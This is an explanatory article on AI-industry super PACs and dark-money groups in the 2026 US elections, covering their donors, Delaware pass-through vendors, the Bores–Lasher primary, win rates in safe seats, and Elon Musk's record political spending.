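Leading the Future registered as a super PAC in August 2025. Josh Vlasto, a long-time Fairshake adviser, runs it with Zac Moffatt. White also names Chris Lehane, who helped set up Fairshake and is now an OpenAI executive, among the people behind the network. OpenAI said in June 2026 that no outside political group represents its views, and Reuters reports that it has denied financing or directing Leading the Future.

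Four people gave the network $12.5 million each in 2025, according to NOTUS: OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman; his wife, Anna Brockman; and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz. The two investors and their firm added $25 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. These donations total $75 million, or about 99 per cent of the $75.8 million that Citation Needed's *Networks*, part of White's tracker, listed for the network's three federal super PACs in July 2026. Most of the rest came from the investor Ron Conway ($500,000), a company linked to Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the data analysis company Palantir ($250,000), and the AI company Perplexity ($100,000).

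Leading the Future passes most of its money to other groups that buy the advertisements. Its filings show that by the autumn it had sent $20 million each to Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans (Koltai, 2026, *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*). The mission statements on the two groups' websites are almost identical apart from the name of the party. Leading the Future sent another $3 million to a Florida committee for state elections.

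The network also includes Build American AI, a dark money nonprofit that received $5 million from Leading the Future in 2025. Such a nonprofit can run "issue ads" that praise or criticise a candidate's record on AI. According to NOTUS, if the ads avoid phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", the group generally has to report only its total income to the tax authorities once a year.

Leading the Future says it wants one national framework for AI. Vlasto denied to CNBC that the group opposes all state laws, and pointed to its support for New York's RAISE Act. But CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026) reports that the governor first persuaded legislators to weaken the bill's reporting requirements and penalties. Leading the Future then accepted the weaker bill, while spending about $8 million to keep Alex Bores, a state legislator who had pushed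 for the stronger version, out of Congress. Build American AI has gone further, according to Common Dreams, by opposing state-level regulation and urging Congress to adopt a White House plan for federal pre-emption.

### Public First and Anthropic's restricted gifts

Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First in response. It wants to preserve the states' power to regulate AI, protect whistleblowers at AI companies and require developers of advanced systems to tell the authorities what they are building. Carson told CNBC that he could accept pre-emption of state laws as part of a "comprehensive federal approach", so the two networks disagree more about how strong a national law must be before it replaces state laws than about whether there should be one.

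Leading the Future has a super PAC at its centre, whereas Public First has a dark money group, Public First Action, which works alongside three super PACs. Koltai found that the group had given $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy, which is for Democrats, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values, which is for Republicans, and $1 million to the bipartisan Public First PAC. The filings do not show who originally supplied that $24.3 million.

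Public First PAC also takes donations directly from individuals, whom it must name. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Anthropic also has a separate, conventional PAC. Each employee can give it up to $5,000 a year, and it can donate directly to candidates.

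Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. In its July announcement, Anthropic (2026) said both gifts were for public education and policy work and "cannot be used to influence the election of any candidate". The restriction surprised people who had followed the first gift, because many news outlets had assumed it would pay for election advertising and neither Anthropic nor Public First had corrected them. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reports that Anthropic revealed the restriction only when Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors.

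Under the restriction, Anthropic's corporate money should not have paid for any of the super PACs' advertisements, but it may still have helped the electoral side. Tax rules prevent this type of nonprofit from making election campaigning its main activity, and lawyers usually take that to mean campaigning must be less than half of its spending. Each dollar Anthropic gives for education therefore allows the nonprofit to spend almost a dollar of other donors' money on elections. A spokesman told Reuters in August that Public First Action had raised $100 million and that about half of its funds go towards elections. If so, Anthropic's $40 million could cover most of the other half.

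"Education" can also come close to campaigning. Public First Action ran an ad saying New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking viewers to call him in support of AI safeguards. Transformer notes that the ad may not count as political activity under tax rules, because it does not tell anyone how to vote.

According to the August figures, about $60 million came from donors other than Anthropic. Carson has said that some of them work at OpenAI, Google and X, but the group will not name them. White is sceptical of both networks and argues that Anthropic's safety proposals often serve to disadvantage its competitors. That charge is hard to test, since a company can sincerely believe in a rule that also benefits it. The same charge applies equally to the investors behind Leading the Future, who would profit from the lighter rules they recommend.

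### Meta, Innovation Council Action and the Guardrails Alliance

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, has concentrated on the states, where legislators have passed most of the AI laws so far. Reuters reports that Meta gave $65 million to four super PACs, which support candidates of both parties in California, Texas, Illinois and elsewhere. One Meta-backed committee spent more than $1.2 million on state-level primaries in Texas, according to The Texas Tribune. Meta owns data centre campuses there, and the legislature is due to consider data centres in 2027.

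Innovation Council Action is a nonprofit aligned with the Trump administration. Taylor Budowich, a former White House deputy chief of staff, leads it, and the White House adviser David Sacks backs it. The group plans to score members of Congress on their support for President Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help or oppose. It has promised to spend about $100 million, but because it is a nonprofit, most of its money cannot go to election campaigning. Its reported donors include the cryptocurrency investors Tyler and Cameron Winklevoss and people connected to Elon Musk's company xAI, according to The Next Web's *AI companies are spending hundreds of millions on the midterms* (2026).

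The Guardrails Alliance is tiny by comparison, with nearly $400,000 in the bank at the end of June 2026. Democratic organisers founded this super PAC with money from technology workers. It supports strong AI safety rules and workers' rights, and it objects to any election spending by AI billionaires.

### Advertisements, primaries and safe seats

Koltai analysed more than 300 online video advertising campaigns and found that the AI networks' ads often do not mention AI. Think Big told Utah voters that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission promoted the Republican Chris Gober in Texas as a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future funded both. Public First's super PACs also ran messages that were friendly or hostile to Trump depending on the audience.

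Advertisers normally talk about whatever persuades people, and AI companies are unpopular. In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had helped. The Guardrails Alliance, which commissioned the poll, had an interest in the result, but the networks' choice of messages suggests that they expected a similar reaction. Avoiding AI in advertisements also weakens any claim that a victory shows public support for the donors' AI policy. The advertisement for Gober came closest to the subject when it said he would invest in technology to "defeat China".

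Both networks spent mostly in primaries, where money is more likely to change the result. Sledge counted $50.7 million in primary spending, of which $21.3 million was for or against Bores. In Texas, American Mission looked for seats whose Republican incumbents were retiring. It paid for nearly half of the advertising for Gober in his primary. In a seat around Lubbock, it stayed out of the first round, in which Tom Sell won 40 per cent of the vote, more than twice as much as any rival. It then spent about $579,000 supporting him in the opening weeks of the runoff. A super PAC that waits like this will win more often, but it will be harder to tell whether its money made any difference.

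General election spending was much smaller and went largely to safe seats. Sledge found in late October that only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Money for a candidate who is certain to win can still buy goodwill. Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Texas Tribune that the groups mainly want to "elect kindred spirits", not convert opponents. Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center, which studies money in politics, thought that policymakers in general would listen to an industry that had spent so much and might do so again. On his account, unspent money is useful too, and any incumbent considering sponsoring a strict AI bill could see that Leading the Future still had $31.5 million at the end of June.

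### Payments through two Delaware companies

Super PACs have to report whom they pay as well as who pays them. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center (2026) complained to the FEC that Think Big and American Mission were evading this duty. Think Big had made 96.8 per cent of its payments to Lantern Production Consultants, and American Mission had made about 94 per cent of its payments to Summit Ridge Media Group. Both companies were registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025 and have addresses at mail centres in Nevada. Neither has a website or any known client outside the Leading the Future network. Yet the super PACs reported paying them for polling, television advertising, text messages, consulting and even banking fees.

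The legal question is whether Lantern and Summit Ridge are real suppliers. Under a 1983 FEC opinion, a campaign that hires an advertising firm does not have to list everyone the firm then pays if the firm is separate from the campaign, negotiates with it at arm's length and expects to have other clients. The Campaign Legal Center argues that both fail these tests and merely pass the money on. It cites the case of Woody Jenkins, a 1996 Senate candidate who paid for automated phone calls through his media firm to hide his dealings with a company linked to the white supremacist David Duke. The FEC treated that as a violation.

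There is a lot of evidence, but it is circumstantial. A new company with one or two clients would not usually provide so many specialised services itself. But the complaint relies on a strict reading of the rule that the FEC has not always adopted. In 2022 three commissioners voted to dismiss a similar case, partly because they thought a committee must name the final recipient only when the company in between is a mere conduit. Leading the Future has told *Wired* that its tactics are legal.

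The payments kept growing after the complaint. By late October, American Mission had reported paying $17.4 million to Summit Ridge, and Think Big had reported paying $21.3 million to Lantern, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis. The FEC still lacked the quorum it needed to act.

A super PAC can coordinate illegally with a candidate by using the same consultants, who know the candidate's plans. With the consultants' names missing, outsiders have little chance of noticing. Nobody has shown that such coordination happened here, and the suppliers may simply not want the public to connect them with AI companies.

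The two networks hide different parts of the money's path. Anyone can trace Greg Brockman's money to Leading the Future and then to Think Big and Lantern, but not to the firm that made the advertisement. Money that Public First Action gives to Jobs and Democracy first appears in public records when it leaves the nonprofit, and the original donor may never appear.

### Why the totals disagree

| Group | Money raised | Money spent | What the figures cover |
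|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $75.8 million | $24.7 million | Three federal super PACs, July 2026 (Citation Needed) |
| Leading the Future | $140 million | Not given | A source's figure for the midterms, August 2026 (Reuters) |
| Public First | $9.2 million | $20.8 million | Three federal super PACs, July 2026 (Citation Needed) |
| Public First Action | $100 million | Not given | The nonprofit's own figure, August 2026 (Reuters) |
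| Meta's committees | $65 million from Meta | Not given | Four super PACs for state races, August 2026 (Reuters) |
| Innovation Council Action | About $100 million promised | Not given | Nonprofit, July 2026 (The Next Web) |
| Guardrails Alliance | Nearly $400,000 in the bank | Not given | Super PAC, end of June 2026 (Axios) |

The biggest differences between the totals come from what each one includes. Leading the Future announced that it and its affiliates had raised $125 million in 2025, but the main super PAC's filing for that year showed $50.3 million. The announced figure also covered nonprofits, whose income the FEC does not publish, and it may have included pledges. Meta's $65 million is missing from most federal counts because it went to state races. Tech Oversight's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026), which uses tax records and other sources as well as FEC data, had counted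 more than $237 million raised by 17 groups by June.

Public First's super PACs seem to have spent more than twice what they raised because a super PAC must report large advertising purchases within a day or two but reports donations monthly or quarterly.

Some totals count the same money more than once. If an investor gives $10 million to Leading the Future, which passes it to Think Big, which spends it on advertising, adding the gift, the transfer and the spending gives $30 million. The Campaign Legal Center's complaint seems to double count in a different way. It lists $25 million each from Andreessen and Horowitz, $50 million from their firm and $25 million from the Brockmans, for a total of $125 million. But the super PACs' combined receipts were only $75.8 million, so the firm's $50 million and the founders' $50 million are probably the same money. Koltai's figure of $125 million from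 these donors probably repeats the error.

The safest figure for the whole election is the $79 million that AI super PACs reported spending on races for 68 House and Senate seats, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026), which cites White's tracker. Cryptocurrency PACs spent more than twice as much, over $170 million from a fund of roughly $260 million, according to *Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026). The AI total is less than 1 per cent of the $11.6 billion in political advertising of all kinds that the research firm AdImpact expected before the election. But more than a quarter of the AI money went into a single House primary in New York.

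## What AI super PAC money did in the 2026 elections

Leading the Future did well in the first primaries of 2026, particularly Republican ones. In March it backed three Republicans in Texas and North Carolina, and all three won, according to Axios' *OpenAI-linked PAC doubles down in Kentucky*. One was Chris Gober, and American Mission spent about $372,000 to air his "MAGA warrior" advertisement (The Texas Tribune, 2026). Donors who want stricter AI rules also had a success that month. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reports that they put more than $1 million behind the Democratic congresswoman Valerie Foushee, and Transformer lists her North Carolina district among the wins.

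The AI and cryptocurrency industries did less well in Illinois, where they "spent big and lost often," according to Fortune (2026). Much of the losing money came from cryptocurrency. White traces $10.3 million of it to a failed campaign against Juliana Stratton in the Senate primary. Leading the Future backed two former members of Congress in House primaries, Melissa Bean, who won, and Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost.

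In May the network spent $1.1 million helping Houston Gaines and Jim Kingston win Republican primaries for safe seats in Georgia. Val Hoyle, a Democrat it supported in Oregon, also won, as did Andy Barr in Kentucky's Republican Senate primary. These results brought the network's record to eight wins in nine races.

Some of the networks' candidates needed little help. *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) reports that Think Big spent more than $700,000 on Dan Koh in a Massachusetts primary where he led by 15 to 20 points. In other races, the AI groups outspent the candidates they supported, and the money could plausibly have mattered. An article carried by ArcaMax quotes Al Olszewski, who lost to one of those candidates, as saying, "There was no way as a grassroots person that I could compete."

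### Alex Bores, Micah Lasher and the RAISE Act

New York's 12th District covers the middle of Manhattan and has the highest income per person of any congressional district. Its long-serving Democratic congressman, Jerry Nadler, was retiring, and the winner of the Democratic primary was almost certain to replace him. Alex Bores, a 35-year-old state legislator who had worked for Palantir, entered the race in October 2025.

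Leading the Future's main target was Bores, who had co-sponsored New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. An early advertisement against him warned that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules", WYSU reports. The industry did not attack Micah Lasher, another state legislator in the race, in the same way, although he had co-sponsored the same law and also supported a data centre moratorium.

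Estimates of AI spending on the race differ by several million dollars, mostly because they include different groups. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) put the support for Bores at $19 million, while *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) put it at about $15 million.

| Estimate | For Bores | Against Bores | Total | Whose money it covers |
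|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sledge | Not given | Not given | $21.3 million | Leading the Future and Public First |
| WYSU | Not given | Not given | Over $23 million | The same two networks |
| Sataua | About $15 million | Over $8.1 million | About $23 million | The same two networks |
| Rogelberg | $19 million | $8 million | $27 million | Leading the Future and all AI super PACs that favour safety rules |
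| WYSU | Not given | Not given | Over $29 million | All AI and technology groups |

Sataua's and Rogelberg's figures nearly match once you include You Can Push Back, a super PAC launched by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen. It spent $3.3 million on Bores, which brings Public First's $15 million to $18.3 million. Smaller groups probably account for the rest of the $29 million WYSU reported, and Sledge may have used a narrower list of committees. Bores said his opponents had spent over $10 million. That is more than the filings show, but he may have included issue ads, which the FEC totals leave out.

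Total outside spending on the race was more than $40 million. Much of the rest probably came from Michael Bloomberg, the billionaire former mayor and Lasher's former boss, who contributed $10 million to support him. No AI company had spent heavily to elect Lasher.

Lasher won on 23 June with 39 per cent of the vote. Bores came second of five, ahead of Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family. In his victory speech Lasher told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

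Bores's supporters think the attack made him a serious contender. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety rules, said Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and ended up losing by only a few thousand votes (Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*). WYSU also said the advertising had mainly raised his profile.

This is plausible, but Calvin was an ally of Bores, and a rise in the polls could have other explanations. Most little-known candidates start low and gain support as voters learn who is running. More than twice as much AI money was also spent for Bores as against him. The attack may have helped him by attracting the spending in his favor, even if the attack ads themselves lost him votes. Comparing his polling before and after the attack cannot separate these effects.

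Bores lost, though not necessarily because of Leading the Future's spending, and the seat went to a co-sponsor of his law. If the network's aim was to have one fewer supporter of AI regulation in Congress, the $8 million did not achieve it. Asked about the result, Josh Vlasto of Leading the Future said only that the network would keep backing candidates who supported a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails".

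Public First did no better. Adam Kovacevich, who runs Chamber of Progress, a centre-left technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Public First's side had wanted to say it had elected "a vocal AI regulation champion". Public First spent about $15 million and got a congressman with similar views who owed it nothing. Lasher had been expected to win anyway, as Rogelberg notes, so the result doesn't prove either network's power.

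Bores said his opponents had tried to make people afraid and had instead learned "how ready people are to push back". The vote in one Manhattan district is weak evidence for that claim about other politicians.

### The general election on 3 November

AI super PAC spending slowed after New York. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on general election races, although its network had $34 million in the bank. Stan reports that *WIRED* put Leading the Future's final general election spending at about $10 million, mostly in safe seats. That fits Sledge's finding that only 5 per cent of direct AI spending had gone to contested general election races.

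Of the $79 million that AI super PACs spent over the whole cycle, White classifies $50.2 million as helping Democrats and $28.8 million as helping Republicans. Her method counts money spent against one Democrat in a primary as help for the other Democrats, and roughly half of the Democratic total was spent on the fight over Bores. Without that spending, the totals for the two parties are similar.

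In competitive general elections, the industry spent the most on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. American Mission and Building the Future, a super PAC that favours data centres, spent $4.8 million supporting her. Rouhandeh reports $4.5 million, and White (2026) reports nearly $4.1 million in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. The figures probably differ because they cover different groups or filings. Graham's Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, used the support against her by calling her "Data Center Darline". Andrews won by 51.1 to 46.7 per cent.

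Some of the $4.8 million was spent on Graham's primary runoff, which she won, so not all of it was lost in November. The same is true of several other races. The table combines figures from Sataua and White.

| Race | Candidate | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Darline Graham (R) | Leading the Future and Building the Future, $4.8 million for | Lost |
| Montana, 1st District | Aaron Flint (R) | Leading the Future, $590,000 for | Lost |
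| North Carolina, 1st District | Laurie Buckhout (R) | Leading the Future, $509,000 for, in the primary; Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against | Lost |
| Florida, 25th District | Jared Moskowitz (D) | Leading the Future, $260,000 for | Won |
| Florida, 25th District | Scott Singer (R) | Public First, $857,000 for | Lost |
| Alabama, 2nd District | Rhett Marques (R) | Public First, $960,000 for, in the primary | Lost |
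| Nebraska, Senate | Pete Ricketts (R) | Public First, about $270,000 for | Won |
| Colorado, 8th District | Gabe Evans (R) | Public First, $600,000 against | Lost |

Leading the Future's candidates won one of these four races, and Public First got the result it wanted in two. The night after the election, Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but two of the Republicans it had helped also lost.

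The candidates' party explains the results better than their donors' views do. AI money backed six Republicans in the table, and only Ricketts won. A conservative AI group called Alliance for a Better Future backed four more, in Senate races in Michigan, Iowa, Maine and Kansas, and all four lost. Democrats won all three races where some AI money favoured them, in Florida, Colorado and North Carolina.

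Democrats generally had a very good election. They did a little more than four points better than public information before the election had suggested, according to *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms* (Yglesias, 2026). That difference is almost as large as Graham's losing margin and larger than Buckhout's. Most Republicans in close races would have lost whoever had paid for their advertising.

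Some of the Democratic swing may have come from anger at the AI industry. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, argues that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. Voters also rejected data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on election day. But Rogelberg cites a survey by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen faster than any other. An issue ranked that low could decide a close race, but it probably did not cause a national swing.

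### Win rates and safe seats

A network that backs enough near-certain winners, as Fairshake did, can get a high win rate without changing a single result.

White's data make it possible to work out how high. She sorted the 171 primary and general election contests in which AI and cryptocurrency super PACs spent money by how close they were expected to be. The last column below illustrates how many contests the super PACs would win if their money had no effect, assuming favourites always win and each side has an even chance in competitive races.

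| Type of contest | Contests | Money spent | Wins if money has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe for the candidate they backed | 105 | $43.9 million | 105 |
| Likely win for the candidate they backed | 20 | $25.0 million | 20 |
| Competitive | 44 | $179.9 million | 22 |
| Backing the underdog | 2 | $0.7 million | 0 |
| Total | 171 | $249.5 million | 147 (86 per cent) |

The super PACs would thus win 86 per cent of their contests even if their advertising had no effect. If it worked very well, and they won 29 of the 44 competitive contests instead of 22, their win rate would rise only to 90 per cent. A journalist cannot tell from either number whether the money had any effect.

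On election night, White's *Election results* listed 88 seats where AI super PACs had spent money in primaries and runoffs. The super PACs got the result they wanted in 80 of them, or 91 per cent, but 28 per cent of the money went to the losing side.

Counting dollars instead of races gives more weight to the contests that matter, but a few large races can dominate the total. By the morning after the election, AI and cryptocurrency super PACs had backed the losing side in nine of the twelve competitive general election races with a result. White counted $74.7 million spent on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. About $64 million of the spending on the losing side was cryptocurrency money in the Ohio Senate race. Without Ohio, the super PACs spent more than twice as much on the winning side as on the losing side, even though they lost eight of the eleven remaining races.

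To find out whether the money worked, researchers would have to estimate how the same candidates would have done without it. One way is to compare each candidate's result with the final polls, then do the same for candidates of the same party in similar races who had no AI money. Suppose the Republicans with AI money finished an average of 4 points behind their polls. If the Republicans without it also finished 4 points behind, the advertising probably had no effect. If the Republicans without it finished 6 points behind, the advertising may have added 2 points, even though most of the candidates it supported lost.

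There are too few races for this to work well. Polls often miss the result of a single race by several points. If the typical miss is 5 points either way, the average over ten races has a margin of error of about 3 points, which is larger than the effect most advertising is likely to have. The networks also choose whom to support, so their candidates may differ from the others in ways the polls don't capture. A network could solve both problems by choosing at random which areas see its advertisements, as political scientists do in field experiments, but it would have little reason to publish a disappointing result.

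Until someone does this, the 2026 results rule out only the stronger claims on each side. The AI super PACs could not reliably elect the candidates they wanted in close races, but their advertising may still have had an effect, perhaps a fairly large one in the low-profile spring primaries.

The spending in those primaries could also influence the new Congress, which will probably have to decide on federal pre-emption. Gober, Bean, Gaines and Kingston were all running in districts where the primary was harder to win than the general election. If the network chose candidates who already agreed with it, it does not need to persuade them later. Michael Beckel of Issue One, which works to reduce the influence of money in politics, told WYSU that such spending shapes "who is at the table" when Congress writes laws.

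### Did the money deter legislators?

The networks may care less about any one seat than about what other politicians learn from it. Kovacevich said Leading the Future wanted legislators to expect an attack if they led a push for AI regulation without the industry's input, while Public First wanted them to expect help. Before the New York result, White said that one junior member of Congress would have little effect on AI law, but that the winning side could use the victory as a threat.

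The model for the AI super PACs was Fairshake's 2024 campaign. Besides helping to defeat Sherrod Brown, Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter in California's Senate race and $2 million against Jamaal Bowman in New York, and both lost. The Argument, an online magazine, concludes that this probably made many other candidates very hesitant to propose rules against cryptocurrency. The effect is hard to confirm because there is no record of the bills that legislators were too nervous to write.

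The known cases involving AI mostly suggest the opposite. Doug Fiefia, a Republican Utah legislator, had sponsored a bill requiring transparency from AI companies, and the White House had pressed him to drop it. He criticised AI super PACs and their donors throughout his state Senate campaign, won, and said he would keep working on the issue. Lasher made his promise to regulate the industry on the night that Leading the Future's target lost. Axios concluded from that week's primaries that challenging the industry was not proving "politically toxic".

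These examples include only people who spoke up, however, and anyone the threats deterred would have stayed quiet. Fiefia and Lasher also won their races, which makes defiance look safer than it may be for someone in a closer race. AI bills had stalled in Congress by the summer, but that is weak evidence that the threats worked. Kovacevich told WYSU that members were still arguing over whether to spend much time on AI legislation at all, and momentum on nearly everything else had stalled too.

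New York's governor obtained a weaker RAISE Act, which is the closest thing to a concession to the super PACs. But direct lobbying or the governor's own views could explain the change as easily as fear of hostile advertising. Bores, who had the most to fear from such advertising, kept campaigning on AI regulation.

A better test would compare state legislators who planned to run for Congress with those who did not, before and after Leading the Future launched in August 2025. Its federal super PACs were a threat mainly to the first group. If that group became less willing than the second to sponsor or vote for AI safety bills, but not bills on other subjects, deterrence would be the most likely explanation. The comparison would be harder in states where Meta's committees were spending on legislative races, because legislators not running for Congress could also be targeted there.

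The New York race probably weakened the threat, whatever its earlier effect. An ambitious legislator could now expect an attack by one AI network to bring in even more money from its rivals. According to an article on Encode AI's website, a person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy said the group was unlikely to run another negative campaign on that scale. But a legislator who can survive attacks from one group of rich donors only with the help of another depends on both, which is a poor result for anyone worried about political equality.

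### Second thoughts at OpenAI

OpenAI had begun to distance itself from the super PAC Leading the Future before the general election campaign started. In June, it said that no outside group represented its views. Ten days later, its president, Greg Brockman, told employees on Slack that he felt terrible about the super PAC becoming "so much of a distraction for people here".

Brockman and his wife had given the network $25 million and, he wrote, had no plans to give more. Leading the Future had said they would give $50 million in total, and told *The New York Times* in February that the second half would arrive by the end of March, but it never did. Brockman did not announce the decision, which became public only when the *Times* reported it on 30 September (Stan, 2026, *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation*).

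The message is good evidence that the donation had caused trouble inside the company. Brockman had described it as a personal gift, but some employees saw it as an attempt by OpenAI's leadership to block AI regulation. In May he had said he disagreed with some of the network's spending decisions. In July a group of employees said they would pool more than $200,000 for the Guardrails Alliance, which later said pressure from inside and outside OpenAI had led to Brockman's reversal. The employees' donation cannot have caused a decision he had announced to staff a month earlier, though their earlier complaints may have.

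None of this shows that Brockman thought the advertising had failed to win votes. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further in early October, saying that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Charles (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively*, treated this as an admission of failure. Altman was speaking about a month before the general election, so he was judging the primaries and the public reaction to the spending. He also had an interest in distancing his company from an unpopular super PAC.

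Leading the Future still had enough money after losing the Brockmans' second gift, because Andreessen Horowitz and its founders had given $50 million. The network finished the election with just over $20 million in the bank, about twice what it had spent on the general election.

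## The largest individual donors: Elon Musk and Sergey Brin

Elon Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, gave about $486 million to candidates and political committees in the 2026 elections, six times what all the AI super PACs spent. His money supported Republicans, who lost both houses of Congress. Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, gave about $102 million to a campaign against a proposed California tax on billionaires, and voters rejected the tax.

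### Door-knocking and $1 million payments in 2024

Musk spent roughly $290 million on the 2024 elections, according to *‘I’ve done enough’* (Stanciuc, 2026). Most of it went through America PAC, the super PAC he founded to help elect Donald Trump. The PAC mainly paid canvassers to visit likely Trump supporters, especially those who often skip elections, and urge them to vote.

A super PAC may not plan its advertising with a candidate, but in March 2024 the FEC advised a Democratic group in Texas that this rule does not cover door-to-door canvassing. Trump's campaign could so share its plans with America PAC and leave much of the canvassing to it. One donor could pay unlimited amounts for work that a campaign normally funds with donations capped at $3,300 per election.

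Trump won all seven swing states. He also gained ground in nearly every other state, including many where America PAC did little, so these wins are weak evidence that the canvassing worked.

In October 2024 America PAC began offering $1 million a day to a registered swing-state voter who had signed its petition supporting free speech and gun rights. Federal law forbids paying people to vote or register. Musk's side said the money was for signing the petition, but critics said it also rewarded registration, since only registered voters could win.

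Larry Krasner, Philadelphia's district attorney, sued on the separate ground that the scheme was an illegal lottery. America PAC's lawyer, Chris Gober, told the court that the group chose the winners as paid spokespeople rather than at random. A lottery requires chance, and the judge let the payments continue. However, Musk had told the public that the winners would be random, and in August 2025 a federal judge in Texas allowed a petition signer's fraud lawsuit to go ahead. Leading the Future later helped Gober, the "MAGA warrior", win a Republican nomination for Congress.

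### The Wisconsin Supreme Court race of April 2025

Musk next tried to end the liberals' four-to-three majority on Wisconsin's Supreme Court, which was at stake in an election on 1 April 2025. Musk and groups he funded spent more than $20 million supporting the conservative candidate, Brad Schimel. America PAC offered voters $100 to sign a petition against "activist judges", and Musk handed out two $1 million cheques at a rally in Green Bay. The state's attorney general sued to stop the cheques, but the courts did not intervene. The liberal candidate, Susan Crawford, won by about 10 points.

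The vote totals are weak evidence that Musk cost Schimel votes, though many people concluded that he had, since Democrats had campaigned against him almost as much as against Schimel. The liberal candidate won the previous election for the court, in 2023, by 11 points, when Musk's unpopularity was not a factor. Between the two elections, the liberal vote rose by about 27 per cent and the conservative vote by about 30 per cent.

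These figures fit at least two explanations. Musk's canvassers may have brought out conservatives while his presence brought out a similar number of liberals, or he may have made little difference, and turnout rose on both sides because Trump's return to office had increased interest in politics. Polls showed that more Wisconsin voters disliked Musk than liked him, but most of those who disliked him would probably have voted for Crawford anyway.

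### The record spending of 2026

In May 2025 Musk said he would do "a lot less" political spending in future. He added that he would spend again if he saw a reason, as Mesa (2026) notes in *Elon Musk Wasted Nearly Half a Billion Dollars on Major Midterm Defeats*. By the eve of the midterms he had given another $427 million to federal political groups, according to Gioino (2026) in *After topping 2024's donor list*. By comparison, George Soros, for decades the best-known donor on the left, has given $243 million of his own money since 1979.

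Published totals for Musk's 2026 giving range from $445 million to $515 million. Mesa's $445 million comes from federal filings up to 14 October. A *New York Times* count reported by Stanciuc reaches $474 million for the same period because it also includes state groups and tax filings. In December, new federal filings showed another $40.9 million from the last weeks of the campaign. Adding that to Mesa's total gives almost exactly the figure in Political Wire's *Elon Musk Gave Record $486 Million to Super PACs* (2026), and adding it to the *Times* total gives almost exactly the $515 million in 14ymedio's *Elon Musk donó más de 500 millones de dólares en las elecciones* (2026).

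| | Up to 14 October | With the December filings |
|---|---|---|
| Federal filings | $445.6 million (Mesa) | $486 million (Political Wire) |
| Federal, state and tax filings | $474 million (Stanciuc) | $515 million (14ymedio) |

Neither total is exactly what Musk spent. America PAC returned $20.3 million to him after the election, but he also gave dark money that does not appear in these records.

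Of the $474 million, about $216 million went to America PAC and $168 million to the Senate Leadership Fund, the main super PAC supporting Senate Republicans. Another $30 million went to the equivalent super PAC for House Republicans. The rest went to other Republican groups and candidates and to state-level efforts.

Much of this money ended up in the Texas Senate race, where the Republican candidate was Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general. Musk gave $158 million to the Senate Leadership Fund, which paid an equal amount to Texas PAC, the largest outside funder of Paxton's side. He gave another $10 million to a different pro-Paxton group, and America PAC built a canvassing operation in the state that the party relied on. The *Times* put Musk's total support for Paxton at about $212 million.

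Paxton lost to James Talarico, the first Democrat to win a Senate race in Texas since 1988. Trump had carried the state by double digits two years earlier. Logan Phillips, who runs an election forecasting site, thought the midterms might be the biggest defeat for big money in American political history, according to *'He basically gets to steer a political party'* (Rogelberg, 2026).

Musk did badly elsewhere too. America PAC's first reported midterm spending, a little over $800,000, went largely to Texas and Maine (CBS News' *Elon Musk-backed super PAC reports $800,000 in first burst of midterm spending*). Republicans lost the Senate races in both states. In Kentucky, Musk gave $10 million to a super PAC supporting Nate Morris for the Senate, but Andy Barr, whom Leading the Future supported, won the nomination. This was a primary, where money usually has the best chance of changing votes.

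Of the 106 candidates Musk backed, 44 lost, according to a BBC count cited in *Jaw-Dropping Scale of Musk’s Election Failure Revealed* (Porter, 2026). The other 62 won, but the count gives a candidate in a safe seat the same weight as Paxton.

### Did Musk get anything for the money?

Two weeks after the election, Musk said he felt "pretty foolish" for spending so much for so little, then added that the result might have been much worse without the spending. These remarks are compatible, because advertising can gain votes without winning the seat. Nobody has a good estimate of how Paxton would have done without the advertising.

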